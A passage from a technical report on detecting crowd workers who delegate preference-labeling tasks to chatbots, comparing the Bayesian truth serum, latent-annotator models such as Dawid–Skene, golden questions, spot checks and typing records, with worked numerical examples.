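The surprisingly popular rule switches to B, the answer a majority vote would choose, once more than one labeler in six delegates. It takes more delegation to change the rule's answer when the gap between answers and forecasts is wider. In Prelec and colleagues' idealized version of the Philadelphia question, 67% of people say yes and the average forecast is 81%. If delegates all said yes and left the average forecast unchanged, they would have to make up 43% of the group before "yes" became surprisingly popular.

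The problem gets worse if the model predicts human opinion accurately. If the delegates correctly forecast that 60% of careful people prefer A but still answer B, the average forecast for A rises to 53%, A's score falls to −0.23, and B's rises to +0.22. Such a gap between a model's forecasts and its answers is plausible. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model's own answers concentrate too heavily on one or two options, while the distribution it forecasts is closer to human opinion.

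BTS rewards honesty on average over many tasks, so the earlier constructed example, whose model is right 70% of the time, is a fairer test than one bad task. In that example, a labeler who delegates should expect 62% of careful labelers to agree with the model, and forecasts accordingly. If nobody else delegates, a careful labeler averages zero on the full score and a delegate averages −0.13. If 30% delegate and forecasts ignore this, careful labelers average −0.06 and delegates +0.14. Delegating scores higher than careful labeling once about 11% of labelers delegate, compared with about 14% under CA and robust BTS. All three thresholds leave out the effort that delegates save.

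BTS has one advantage over CA, which pays a group more when everyone delegates. BTS scores always add up to zero, so a group can't raise its total pay by delegating, though its members would still earn the same flat fee for less work. A requester who dropped the forecast score and paid only the information score would lose this limit on total pay. If everyone gave the model's answer and forecast 62% agreement, each labeler would earn 0.48 per task, nearly four times the 0.13 they would earn if everyone worked carefully.

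### Forecasts that allow for delegates

No published study appears to have tried BTS on people who could consult a language model. The closest match is a theory in a paper by Mytsyk and colleagues. The paper uses BTS to train models, with 64 answers sampled from one model in place of human respondents. In the theory, some respondents repeat a user's stated view whatever they believe. If forecasts assume that everyone answers honestly, that view turns out to be more common than predicted, and BTS rewards the respondents who repeat it. But if forecasts correctly account for how many respondents do this, honest answers score higher in a large enough group.

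In the case with 30% delegates, a labeler who had forecast 50% for A would now forecast 35%. A's share of 42% would again be surprisingly high, and its score would return to +0.18. The correction works only if labelers know that the model chooses B on this task. In Mytsyk and colleagues' setting, every respondent can see the user's view, but a careful labeler comparing two poems doesn't know which one a chatbot would pick. Knowing only that 30% of labelers delegate helps little. In the 70%-accurate example, it changes the delegates' average score from +0.14 to +0.12 and the careful labelers' from −0.06 to −0.05.

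### Where BTS could still help

BTS could work where few people delegate, which Xu and Malkin's surveys suggest may be true of Prolific but not of Mechanical Turk.

Forecasts might also help identify labelers who delegate to a chatbot. A number between 0 and 100 is more distinctive than a choice between A and B, and labelers who ask the same chatbot may submit the same unusual number on task after task. Such matches would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove delegation, since people also favor certain round numbers. Checking for matches could also miss some delegation, because a chatbot's forecast may vary with how a labeler phrases the question.

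Accuracy alone is unlikely to distinguish people from models when they forecast the answers of a broad population. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. They asked the models for either a single answer or a probability for each option, then compared the pooled results with the real distribution of answers. They scored the gap from 0 (identical distributions) to 1.

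| Survey | Gap when models gave one answer | Gap when models gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes in the United States | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| Values in 63 countries | 0.232–0.382 | 0.037–0.046, excluding one model that often gave invalid output |

The models did much worse at describing how groups differ. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Overall, the models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and the larger models were no better at this than the small ones.

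A requester could use this weakness by asking for two forecasts, such as how many labelers under 30 and how many over 60 will prefer the looser poem. An exaggerated gap would be a sign of delegation. But careful labelers may also exaggerate such gaps, and the requester would need enough labels from each group to measure the real gap. The four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, are also older than the ones labelers can use now. Nobody appears to have tested this check on preference labels.

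### Conditioning BTS on a model's answer

Zhang and colleagues' conditioned CA suggests a way to fix BTS. The requester could run a model on each task, show its answer to every labeler, and then ask them to predict other labelers' answers. Labelers would then know which answer those who delegate are likely to give. This appears untested in published work, so only calculations support it.

The table shows average full scores for the example with the 70%-accurate model, when 30% of labelers delegate. In the last row, the requester's model gives the same answer as the model used by delegating labelers on only 90% of tasks, and the forecasts also account for these mismatches.

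| Requester's model answer | Forecasts allow for delegates? | Careful labeler | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| Hidden | Yes | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Shown | No | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Shown | Yes | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Shown, 90% match | Yes | +0.01 | −0.03 |

Showing the requester's model's answer and allowing for delegates restores the reward for careful work. If delegates' models always match the requester's, careful labelers still average +0.09 and delegates −0.01 when 90% of labelers delegate. Few labelers then contradict the model, so one who does so when it is wrong earns a large information score. If the models match 90% of the time, delegates score higher than careful labelers by the time 60% of labelers delegate, because only delegates know when their own model's answer differs from the requester's.

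Labelers would need only a rough idea of how many of their peers delegate. If they thought the share was 10% when it was really 30%, careful labelers would still average +0.01 and those who delegate −0.02. After each batch, the requester could help by publishing how often labelers had chosen the model's answer.

A more serious objection is that the repair shows every labeler a ready-made answer. Some who would have read both poems may stop reading them, and the model's choice may sway others. Either effect would reduce the independent judgment the requester is paying for, and the calculation leaves out both.

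The requester could avoid both problems by keeping the model's answer hidden and dropping the forecasts. It would compare each answer's share on a task with that answer's average share on other tasks where the model made the same choice. With a perfect match and 30% delegating, careful labelers would average an information score of 0.15 and delegates −0.04. Without forecasts, this would no longer be BTS. It would be a relative of conditioned CA that uses logarithms, and it would need far more than three to five labels on each comparison to measure the shares.

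## Inferring each labeler's reliability from the labels

*Latent-annotator models* estimate the hidden ("latent") right answer to each task and each labeler's error rates, using only the table of who gave which answer to which task. A requester can therefore apply them to a finished dataset, whereas peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum have to be in place before the work starts, because they change labelers' pay or the questions they answer.

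Methods that infer reliability from the labels are the easiest remedy to adopt, because the requester can run them on labels bought years ago without contacting the labelers or paying for new answers. The same calculation corrects the labels and ranks the labelers. It also makes use of less accurate labelers. Someone who is right 60% of the time still gets a small weight, and someone who reliably gives the opposite of the correct answer is as useful as someone who is reliably correct.

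### Two steps, repeated

Dawid and Skene devised the original model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for medical records, where a recorded answer may be wrong and nobody knows the true one. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the model has been a "workhorse for crowdsourcing" ever since.

The model gives each labeler a *confusion matrix*, which lists how often the labeler gives each answer when each answer is right. A careful labeler in the constructed example has this one:

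| | Answers A | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 80% | 20% |
| B is right | 20% | 80% |

Someone who leans towards the first response would have a higher percentage in both cells of the first column. A two-way choice needs two separate numbers per labeler, but a six-point scale needs 30, and NVIDIA's labelers gave only about 19 to 31 labels each. With so few labels per person, the requester would have to merge some of the six answer options or assume a simpler pattern of errors.

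If the requester knew the right answers, it could count each labeler's mistakes. If it knew how often each labeler makes mistakes, it could work out the probable right answers. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two. Let $\mu_i$ be the current probability that A is right on task $i$, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if labeler $j$ answered A there and 0 otherwise. The first step estimates how often the labeler answers A when A is right:

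$$\alpha_j=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}$$

A matching formula covers the tasks where B is right. The second step updates each task:

$$\mu_i=\frac{p\,a_i}{p\,a_i+(1-p)\,b_i}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks on which A is right, $a_i$ is the probability of the votes on task $i$ if A is right, and $b_i$ is their probability if B is right. The model computes $a_i$ and $b_i$ by multiplying the labelers' individual probabilities, which is correct only if labelers' errors are independent given the truth.

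Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all label the same 100 tasks, each with two possible answers, A and B. For simplicity, each labeler's accuracy is the same whichever answer is correct, so one number determines that labeler's whole matrix.

| Votes | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 39 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 15 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 19 |
| Cara disagrees with the other two | 27 |

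The first guess for each task is the majority answer. Ana then appears to be right on 85% of tasks, Ben on 81% and Cara on 73%. On the 15 tasks where Ana disagrees with the other two, the votes have a probability of 0.85 × 0.19 × 0.27 = 0.044 if she is right and 0.15 × 0.81 × 0.73 = 0.089 if she is wrong, so she has a 33% chance of being right. The next round counts her as right on a third of those tasks and adjusts the others in the same way. The three accuracies become 83%, 77% and 66%.

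In the sixth round of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure," Ana's chance of being right on the 15 tasks passes 50%. The accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 70% for Ben and 60% for Cara. These give Ana a 72% chance, so her label replaces the majority's. Her estimate is the highest because she agrees with Ben on 66 tasks and with Cara on 58, while Ben and Cara agree on only 54. If errors are independent, only higher accuracy can explain why she agrees with both more than they agree with each other.

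### Labelers who answer without looking

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) replaces the confusion matrix with a simpler model of labeler error. Each labeler has some probability of trying on each task. Labelers who try always answer correctly, while those who don't try draw from a personal mix of answers that is the same for every task, such as always choosing the first option. Hovy and colleagues knew that people who try still make mistakes, but they wanted the model to focus on answers unrelated to the truth.

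They tested MACE on three language tasks that both Mechanical Turk workers and experts had completed. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, MACE was right on 93% of items, compared with 90% for majority vote. On the other two tasks the gain was one percentage point or nothing. MACE made a larger difference in estimating labelers' reliability. The best version's trust scores had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with labelers' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for their average agreement with others. MACE can also leave out the items with the least certain answers. Dropping the least certain quarter of items raised accuracy on the sentence task to 98%.

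Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, gave a formal definition of a *spammer*, a labeler whose answers don't depend on the truth. If $\alpha$ is how often a labeler answers A when A is right and $\beta$ is how often the labeler answers B when B is right, the score is

$$S=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2$$

Raykar and Yu's score is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for a spammer, such as someone who always answers A or tosses a coin. Their algorithm initially assumes that labelers are spammers, drops those whose answers don't suggest otherwise, and re-estimates the labels from the rest. They mention that a spammer might be "a bot pretending to be a human annotator," but in 2012 they had in mind a bot that answered at random.

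These methods still work for the problem they were built for. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on simulated labelers and found that it recovered the right labels markedly better than majority vote, and that its labels also produced a better classifier.

### One chatbot, counted twice

A labeler who delegates is not a spammer in Raykar and Yu's sense, because a chatbot's answers depend on the true label. With the 70%-accurate chatbot of the constructed example, a delegate scores 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a careful labeler. With an 85%-accurate chatbot, the delegate would score 0.49 and rank above the careful labelers. In MACE, the 70% delegate would be equivalent to someone who reads two tasks in five and clicks at random on the rest. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on artificial crowds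 with many bad labelers, but those labelers either chose at random or always gave the same answer.

The greater harm is to the labels. Suppose one careful labeler answers A, two delegates answer B, and the requester somehow knows everyone's accuracy. A model that treats the three as independent calculates

$$\frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(A)}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=1.36$$

and gives B a probability of 58%. But the second delegate has only repeated the first. If the chatbot counts once, the ratio is 0.58 and A is right with a probability of 63%.

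The error grows with the number of labelers. If five careful labelers answer A and ten delegates answer B, treating all fifteen answers as independent gives B an 82% probability of being correct. Counting the chatbot's answer only once gives A a 99.8% probability.

Buying more labels doesn't help if they come from the same chatbot. If five delegates agree, the calculated probability that their answer is right rises to 98.6%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this for requesters who keep collecting judgments on a label until they are confident in it. If the judges share a lasting bias, a method that treats their judgments as independent can give a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 100%. They also identify conditions under which repeated checks can't distinguish a correct label from a shared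 mistake, so the requester needs a different kind of evidence. Their remedy jointly tracks the probability that the label is right and the probability that the judges share a bias. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, it cut the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking the two separately.

### How the chatbot's answer becomes the truth

In practice, the requester doesn't know anyone's accuracy and has to estimate it from the same table. Suppose three careful labelers and two delegates all label a large set of tasks from the constructed example. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority answer and proceeds as follows. The last column covers tasks on which all three careful labelers disagree with the chatbot.

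| Round | Delegates' estimated accuracy | Careful labelers' estimated accuracy | Estimated chance that the chatbot is right against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 78% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 66% | 98% |
| Final | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The delegates always agree, so they are on the winning side of most votes and start with higher accuracy estimates. That gives their answers more weight in the next round, which raises their estimates again. After a few rounds, the model's "truth" is the chatbot's answer. The model then estimates the delegates' accuracy at 100% and the careful labelers' at 62%, the rate at which they agree with the chatbot. Yet when all three careful labelers disagree with the chatbot, they are right 96% of the time.

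Dawid and Skene's method produces labels that are right on 70% of tasks, the chatbot's own accuracy. A majority vote among all five labelers would be right on 85%, and one among the three careful labelers alone on 90%. A requester who then dismissed the labelers with the lowest estimated reliability would dismiss the three careful ones.

The method can mistake the chatbot's answers for the truth even when fewer than two in five labelers delegate. Treating those answers as the truth makes the delegates' answers perfectly predictable and each careful labeler's answers only a little harder to predict. If every task had many labels and more than about 21% of labelers delegated, the table would fit the independence assumption better with the chatbot's answers as the truth than with the right answers. Below that share, the method should normally find the right answers. A single delegate does no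 special harm, since nobody else repeats the chatbot's mistakes.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. Dawid and Skene's method separated bad labelers from the original ones well when few of them copied GPT-4, but much less well as the share of copies rose to a fifth. When all the bad labelers answered at random or repeated the most common label, the method often beat conditioned CA.

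### Models that allow for shared errors

Statisticians have met this problem in medicine, where two diagnostic tests that measure the same substance in the blood tend to be wrong about the same patients. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, to allow for this an analyst has to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from knowing how they work. But a requester rarely knows which labelers use the same chatbot.

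Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate the dependence from the votes themselves. They borrow the *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms influence one another. If the right label is $y$ and judge $j$ votes $J_j$ (0 or 1), the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

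$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ is judge $j$'s own leaning towards 1. The number $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. Setting every $W_{jk}$ to zero gives the independent model.

They prove by example that assuming independence can reverse the best answer. Judges 1 and 3 behave alike, and judge 2 differs from both. Both labels are equally likely beforehand, and the votes on one item are 0, 1 and 1.

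| | If the right label is 0 | If the right label is 1 | Resulting chance of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of these votes | 0.48% | 0.02% | 3.8% |
| Probability assuming independence | 0.23% | 7.0% | 96.8% |

The independent calculation uses each judge's true error rates and still gets the wrong answer with near certainty. The example is odd, though, because judges 1 and 3 vote for the wrong label more often than the right one.

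A second result avoids that oddity. Each judge is better than chance, but when the right label is 1, the judges' votes shift together, usually towards 1 but sometimes towards 0. When the right label is 0, their votes are less correlated. A rule that uses the strength of the judges' agreement can tell these cases apart, and its error rate falls to zero as judges are added. A rule that assumes independence treats a shared shift towards the wrong label as overwhelming evidence for that label. If label 1 is right half the time and the judges shift towards 0 on a fifth of those items, this rule will be wrong on 10% of all items however many judges vote.

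Delegation is a simpler case if the requester shuffles the two responses, because delegates then agree just as strongly when A is right as when B is. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that when the dependence between judges is the same whichever label is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights corrected for that dependence. In the constructed example, a careful vote has a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ and an independent vote with 70% accuracy has a weight of 0.85. Two delegates to the same chatbot have a combined weight of 0.85.

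On real data, Balasubramanian and colleagues had six language models judge the relevance of search results, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries. The full Ising model was right on 90%, 79% and 68% of items, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. Because all the judges were models, the test shows that the method can handle errors that models share, but not that it can tell models from people. The method also needs a number for every pair of judges. Six judges make 15 pairs, while NVIDIA's 6,400 labelers would make over 20 million, and most of those pairs probably never labeled the same task.

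Grouping labelers or tasks reduces the number of estimates. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes a method for crowds, *enhanced Bayesian classifier combination*, that splits tasks with the same right answer into subtypes and lets labelers' errors vary by subtype. For example, the tasks where response A is right might split into those where A is longer and those where it is shorter. If a chatbot favors long responses, labelers who use it will make most of their mistakes together on the second subtype, and the method need not treat those mistakes as independent. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) addresses workers who copy one another by jointly estimating each worker's accuracy and dependence on others.

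*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors drive all the judges' scores. One is quality, and the rest are shared distractions such as length or style. The method separates these factors and weights judges by how closely they follow quality. Across 12 public benchmarks, where the judges were again language models, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

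### Adding the requester's own model

A latent-annotator model can also use answers from the requester's own chatbot, most obviously by treating the chatbot as one more labeler. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method in much this way, with two language models as the only annotators and 400 human labels to anchor the estimates. The human labels are essential there because, for a two-way choice, two annotators' answers supply only three independent numbers, while Dawid and Skene's model has five unknowns.

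Adding the chatbot as an independent labeler is the wrong way to detect delegates. In the five-labeler example, it would increase the votes for the chatbot's answer from two to three.

Conditioning on the chatbot's answer, as conditioned CA does, works better. The requester fits the model separately to the tasks on which its chatbot chose A and those on which it chose B. Within each group, a delegate to the same chatbot always gives the same answer, and so scores $(1+0-1)^2=0$, like an ordinary spammer. Careful labelers still score 0.36. If the method starts from vote shares, it gives the delegates no weight after the first round, and its labels are right on 90% of tasks, as good as a vote among the careful labelers alone.

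This repair appears untested on real labels, and it needs an even closer match between the delegates' chatbot and the requester's than conditioned CA does. In the five-labeler example, once the two chatbots disagree on more than about 3% of tasks, the model fits the delegates' shared differences from the requester's chatbot better than it fits the right answers. The requester would then need to combine conditioning with one of the models of dependent labelers.

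### Which group is human?

A good model of dependence may separate the labelers into two groups, each with its own pattern of agreement, without showing which group's answers to trust. Suppose there are two groups of ten, and labelers agree on 80% of tasks with members of their own group and on 60% with members of the other. If the groups swapped names, the table of labels would have the same statistics, so no calculation on it can show which group reads the responses. Both groups might even be human, since people who like rhyming couplets may consistently disagree with people who like looser verse. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't allow for such differences in taste, because it assumes one right answer per task.

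The table isn't always so symmetrical. Identical answers from two labelers on 50 goldfish-poem comparisons would be suspicious, because careful labelers who agree 68% of the time would almost never match on all 50. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) claims that collusion is "impossible to detect" without true labels, which is too strong for blatant copying. But labelers who delegate to several chatbots, or to one that varies its answers, won't match perfectly, and careful people who follow a detailed rulebook may agree almost as often as chatbots do.

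Every method needs an assumption to choose between explanations that fit the labels equally well. In Dawid and Skene's model, swapping A and B in all the inferred answers and reversing every labeler's accuracy would fit the labels just as well. Analysts usually rule this out by assuming that most labelers do better than chance. Zhao and colleagues infer several hidden factors and by default treat the one behind the strongest shared variation among judges as quality. If many labelers delegate, that factor could instead be the chatbot's influence. For cases where the default may fail, they suggest using a small set of items that people have rated.

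A few trusted labels can show which group of labelers is more reliable if the requester collects them on tasks where the groups disagree. In the five-labeler example, the careful majority and the chatbot disagree on about a third of tasks, and the careful majority is right on 79% of those. Suppose the requester gives 25 of the disputed tasks to someone known to work without a chatbot, who is also right 80% of the time. There is about a 97% chance that this person will agree with the careful majority on more of those tasks than with the chatbot. A requester who already mixes in golden questions, which are tasks with known answers, can use those instead, but only the ones on which the two groups disagree will help.

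Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that trusted labels can help even in a much worse crowd, where an unknown share of the workers rate items reliably and the rest may do anything, including conspire. The manager can still pick out nearly all the good items by rating a number of them that doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. If half the items are good and the manager accepts 10% bad ones in the final selection, the manager needs to rate about 200 items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But if half the workers are reliable, each worker would have to rate about 160,000 items by the same estimate, so the method is impractical for a labeling contract even though the guarantee holds in principle.

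## Checking the work and planting known answers

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and latent-annotator models all judge labelers by how their answers relate to other people's. A low score from these methods is only indirect evidence of delegation, because it can also come from difficult tasks, unusual taste or bad luck. Some researchers therefore prefer to tackle delegation directly by discouraging it, recording signs of it while people work, or planting tasks whose answers the requester already knows. A paste record or a wrong answer to a planted question is evidence about one person's work, regardless of what other labelers did.

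### Requests and barriers

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* tested ways to deter model use in July 2023. The researchers paid Prolific workers to summarize medical abstracts, the same kind of task as in the group's earlier study on Mechanical Turk. They first gave the task to 161 workers without mentioning AI. Using a classifier like the one in that study, they estimated the rate of model use at 33% to 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied and pasted text, but only 9% of the others.

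The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and three page designs. The neutral instructions said only that the researchers expected good summaries and would inspect some. The indirect request asked workers to use their own words. The direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor for AI use. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimates of model use.

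| Instructions | Ordinary text | Image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either barrier cut estimated use of language models by almost half. On average, the direct request lowered use by about six percentage points and each barrier by seven or eight. The indirect request lowered it by two, which could be chance. Because the direct request came with a warning about monitoring, it's unclear whether the request or the warning mattered.

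The researchers also asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their accounts. In the group with neutral instructions and ordinary text, 16% said yes. But people underreport their AI use: implausible speed or traces of pasted chatbot text showed that 31 of the 720 workers had used a model, and only 11 of them admitted it.

Deterrence also affected quality, measured by how many of an abstract's key terms each summary kept. The direct request lowered that number by 5.8%, perhaps because workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Summaries flagged as machine-written kept 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for the rest, but they were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 46% against 27%. Banning chatbots might therefore give worse results to a requester who only wants good summaries. Chatbots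 are more of a problem when the goal is to learn the range of human preferences, because their answers vary less than people's.

Barriers can also hide evidence, because a page that blocks pasting produces no record of pasted text. Blocking pasting also led to more junk answers in Xu and Malkin's work on Mechanical Turk. The version published in 2025 advises requesters to update their barriers as models become more capable. Blocking pasting probably does little for preference labels, because labelers enter them with a click.

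### Paying for known answers

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to tie pay to *golden questions*, tasks with known answers that a company mixes in with ordinary ones. In the paper's contract, the company estimates a labeler's effort from their answers to $n$ golden questions. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The labeler knows this rule and chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against work.

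If labelers' effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly become reliable, and the chance of a diligent labeler failing through bad luck would fall exponentially with $n$. But labelers adjust to the test. When it is long and precise, someone comfortably above the pass mark is almost sure of the bonus and can ease off at little risk. To prevent this, the company has to set the pass mark close to the effort it wants, so a labeler who makes exactly that effort will sometimes fail. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of such a failure shrinks only in proportion to

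$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

Suppose the chance is 10% with 25 golden questions. At this rate, 100 questions would reduce it to about 4%, whereas an exponential decline would reduce it to 0.01%. The company could instead pay in proportion to the average score. Its loss from being unable to observe effort would then shrink faster, in proportion to $1/n$, but it would have less control over how much effort the labeler chooses.

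The theory implies two requirements for golden questions. Careful people must agree on the answer, or a wrong answer would not be evidence of carelessness. The questions must also look like ordinary tasks, or labelers could save their effort for the questions that affect their pay. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions. To find them, they run a reward model on the unlabeled comparisons and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove bad ones. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about.

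In a test of the approach, 90 people from Prolific judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction that identified each as an attention check and gave the answer.

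| Golden questions | Accuracy on other tasks, passed | Accuracy on other tasks, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good labelers from poor ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Questions that a chatbot gets wrong

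This way of choosing golden questions works against careless clicking but very poorly against labelers who delegate, because it selects the comparisons that are easiest for a language model. In the experiment, the reward model's predicted probability was above 99.99% for both golden questions. A chatbot would probably get them right too, so a labeler who copied its answers would collect the bonus.

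Ordinary attention checks have the same weakness. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test by Prolific, Gordon's employer, in which AI agents passed 68% of such checks and people passed 86%. The only agent that failed them at a significant rate was one Prolific had built.

A golden question exposes delegation only if careful people and the chatbot answer it differently. Suppose a requester plants ten golden questions and sets a pass mark of six, and careful labelers are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier constructed example. The table shows how often each kind of labeler passes.

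| Golden questions | Careful labeler | Delegates half the tasks | Delegates every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot always right | 97% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Chatbot right on 70% | 97% | 92% | 85% |
| Chatbot always wrong | 97% | 17% | 0% |

In the last row, a labeler who delegates half the tasks gets all of those wrong and 80% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 40%. Even these questions are less effective against labelers who delegate less, since someone who delegates one task in five would still pass 73% of the time.

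To find such questions, a requester can have several trusted people label ordinary tasks without AI, run popular chatbots on the same tasks, and keep the tasks where the people agree with one another but not with the chatbots. In the constructed example, three trusted labelers would unanimously contradict the chatbot on about 16% of tasks, so getting ten golden questions would require labeling about 63 tasks. With three judgments per task at two minutes each, that would take a little over six hours of work.

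Better models make these questions scarcer and less reliable. If the chatbot were right on 95% of tasks, the same search would take about 300 tasks and 30 hours. In nearly a quarter of the resulting questions, the chatbot would be right and all three people wrong. A careful labeler would then fail the ten-question test about 22% of the time, up from 3%. More trusted labelers per task would reduce these errors but raise the cost.

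Golden questions of this kind also become less effective over time. A new version of a chatbot may correctly answer questions that the old one got wrong, and labelers who delegate to it will then pass. Labelers may also come to recognize reused questions. The requester therefore needs a steady supply of new questions and has to retest old ones whenever a popular chatbot changes. The requester also has to be confident that people agree on the answer, so the method works better when one response contains a subtle factual error than when the choice is between two goldfish poems.

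People can also fail questions that software fails. In Gordon's test, no AI agent passed all three tasks based on visual illusions, but 29% of the people also failed at least one.

### Spot checks

A requester without golden questions can have a trusted reviewer redo some of a labeler's tasks and count how often the two agree. In a companion paper on monitoring preference labelers, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show why this takes so many tasks. If a labeler is careful on a share $\eta$ of tasks and guesses on the rest, the chance of agreeing with the reviewer is

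$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how closely the preferences of careful labelers and the reviewer coincide. Two careful people in the constructed example agree 68% of the time, so $c$ is 0.36. A labeler who guesses on a fifth of tasks would agree with the reviewer 64.4% of the time, less than four points below a fully careful one. That is why an expert would have to inspect hundreds of labels per person. A company that assesses its labelers weekly would face that cost every week, and it would also need some way to assess the reviewers.

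A proposed check that is cheaper than using a reviewer is to show labelers some tasks twice and see whether they give the same answer. People agree with themselves more than with others, so a repeated task reveals more about effort than a reviewed one. If careful labelers repeated their own answers 90% of the time, this check would need about a fifth as many tasks as a reviewer would. But it is designed to catch guessing, and labelers who delegate to a language model also look consistent.

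Catching a delegate by their simple rate of agreement with a reviewer is even harder. In the constructed example, a careful labeler agrees with the reviewer on 68% of tasks and a delegate on 62%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the reviewer would have to redo about 680 tasks, far more than NVIDIA's labelers did on average. At two minutes each, that would take nearly 23 hours.

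The requester can save most of this work by running its own model on the reviewed tasks and counting only those where the reviewer disagrees with the model. If the delegate uses the same model, the reviewer has to redo only about 26 tasks to find ten that count. A careful labeler would agree with the reviewer on about six of those ten, and a delegate on none. If the requester's model matched the delegate's on only 90% of tasks, the delegate would agree with the reviewer on about one. A mismatch between the models weakens this check less than it weakens conditioned CA, because delegates gain nothing from sharing a chatbot's quirks when the requester compares them with a reviewer who doesn't use one. Reviewing also takes less work per labeler if many people do the same tasks, since one review can serve for all of them.

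### Records of how people work

Requesters can also record what labelers do on the page. Rilla and colleagues list typing rhythm, mouse movements, window switches and attempts to copy or paste among the common indicators. They consider window switching the most useful for detecting people who use a model for part of their work.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed the typing records of 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers compared each flagged record with the final answer by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations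 higher than the others on the studies' tasks and were more than twice as likely to share a location with someone else in the study.

A typing record is better evidence than an impression of style because a second person can examine it. But it shows only that the text came from elsewhere and doesn't identify the source.

Prolific's help page *What are authenticity checks?* describes two automated checks that the company sells to researchers. One looks for behavior such as pasting and switching tabs, but only on questions with written answers. The other looks for signs of automated software on questions of any type. Neither is designed to detect a person who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and then clicks the one it chose. If researchers also ask for a written reason for each preference, the first check can cover that text, though Prolific advises against using it for very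 short answers.

Gordon reports that when Prolific's check on written answers flags a response, it is right 98.7% of the time, and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. For the software check, Prolific compared several methods on 125 people and on 125 surveys completed by five AI agents.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's software check | 100% | 0% |
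| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
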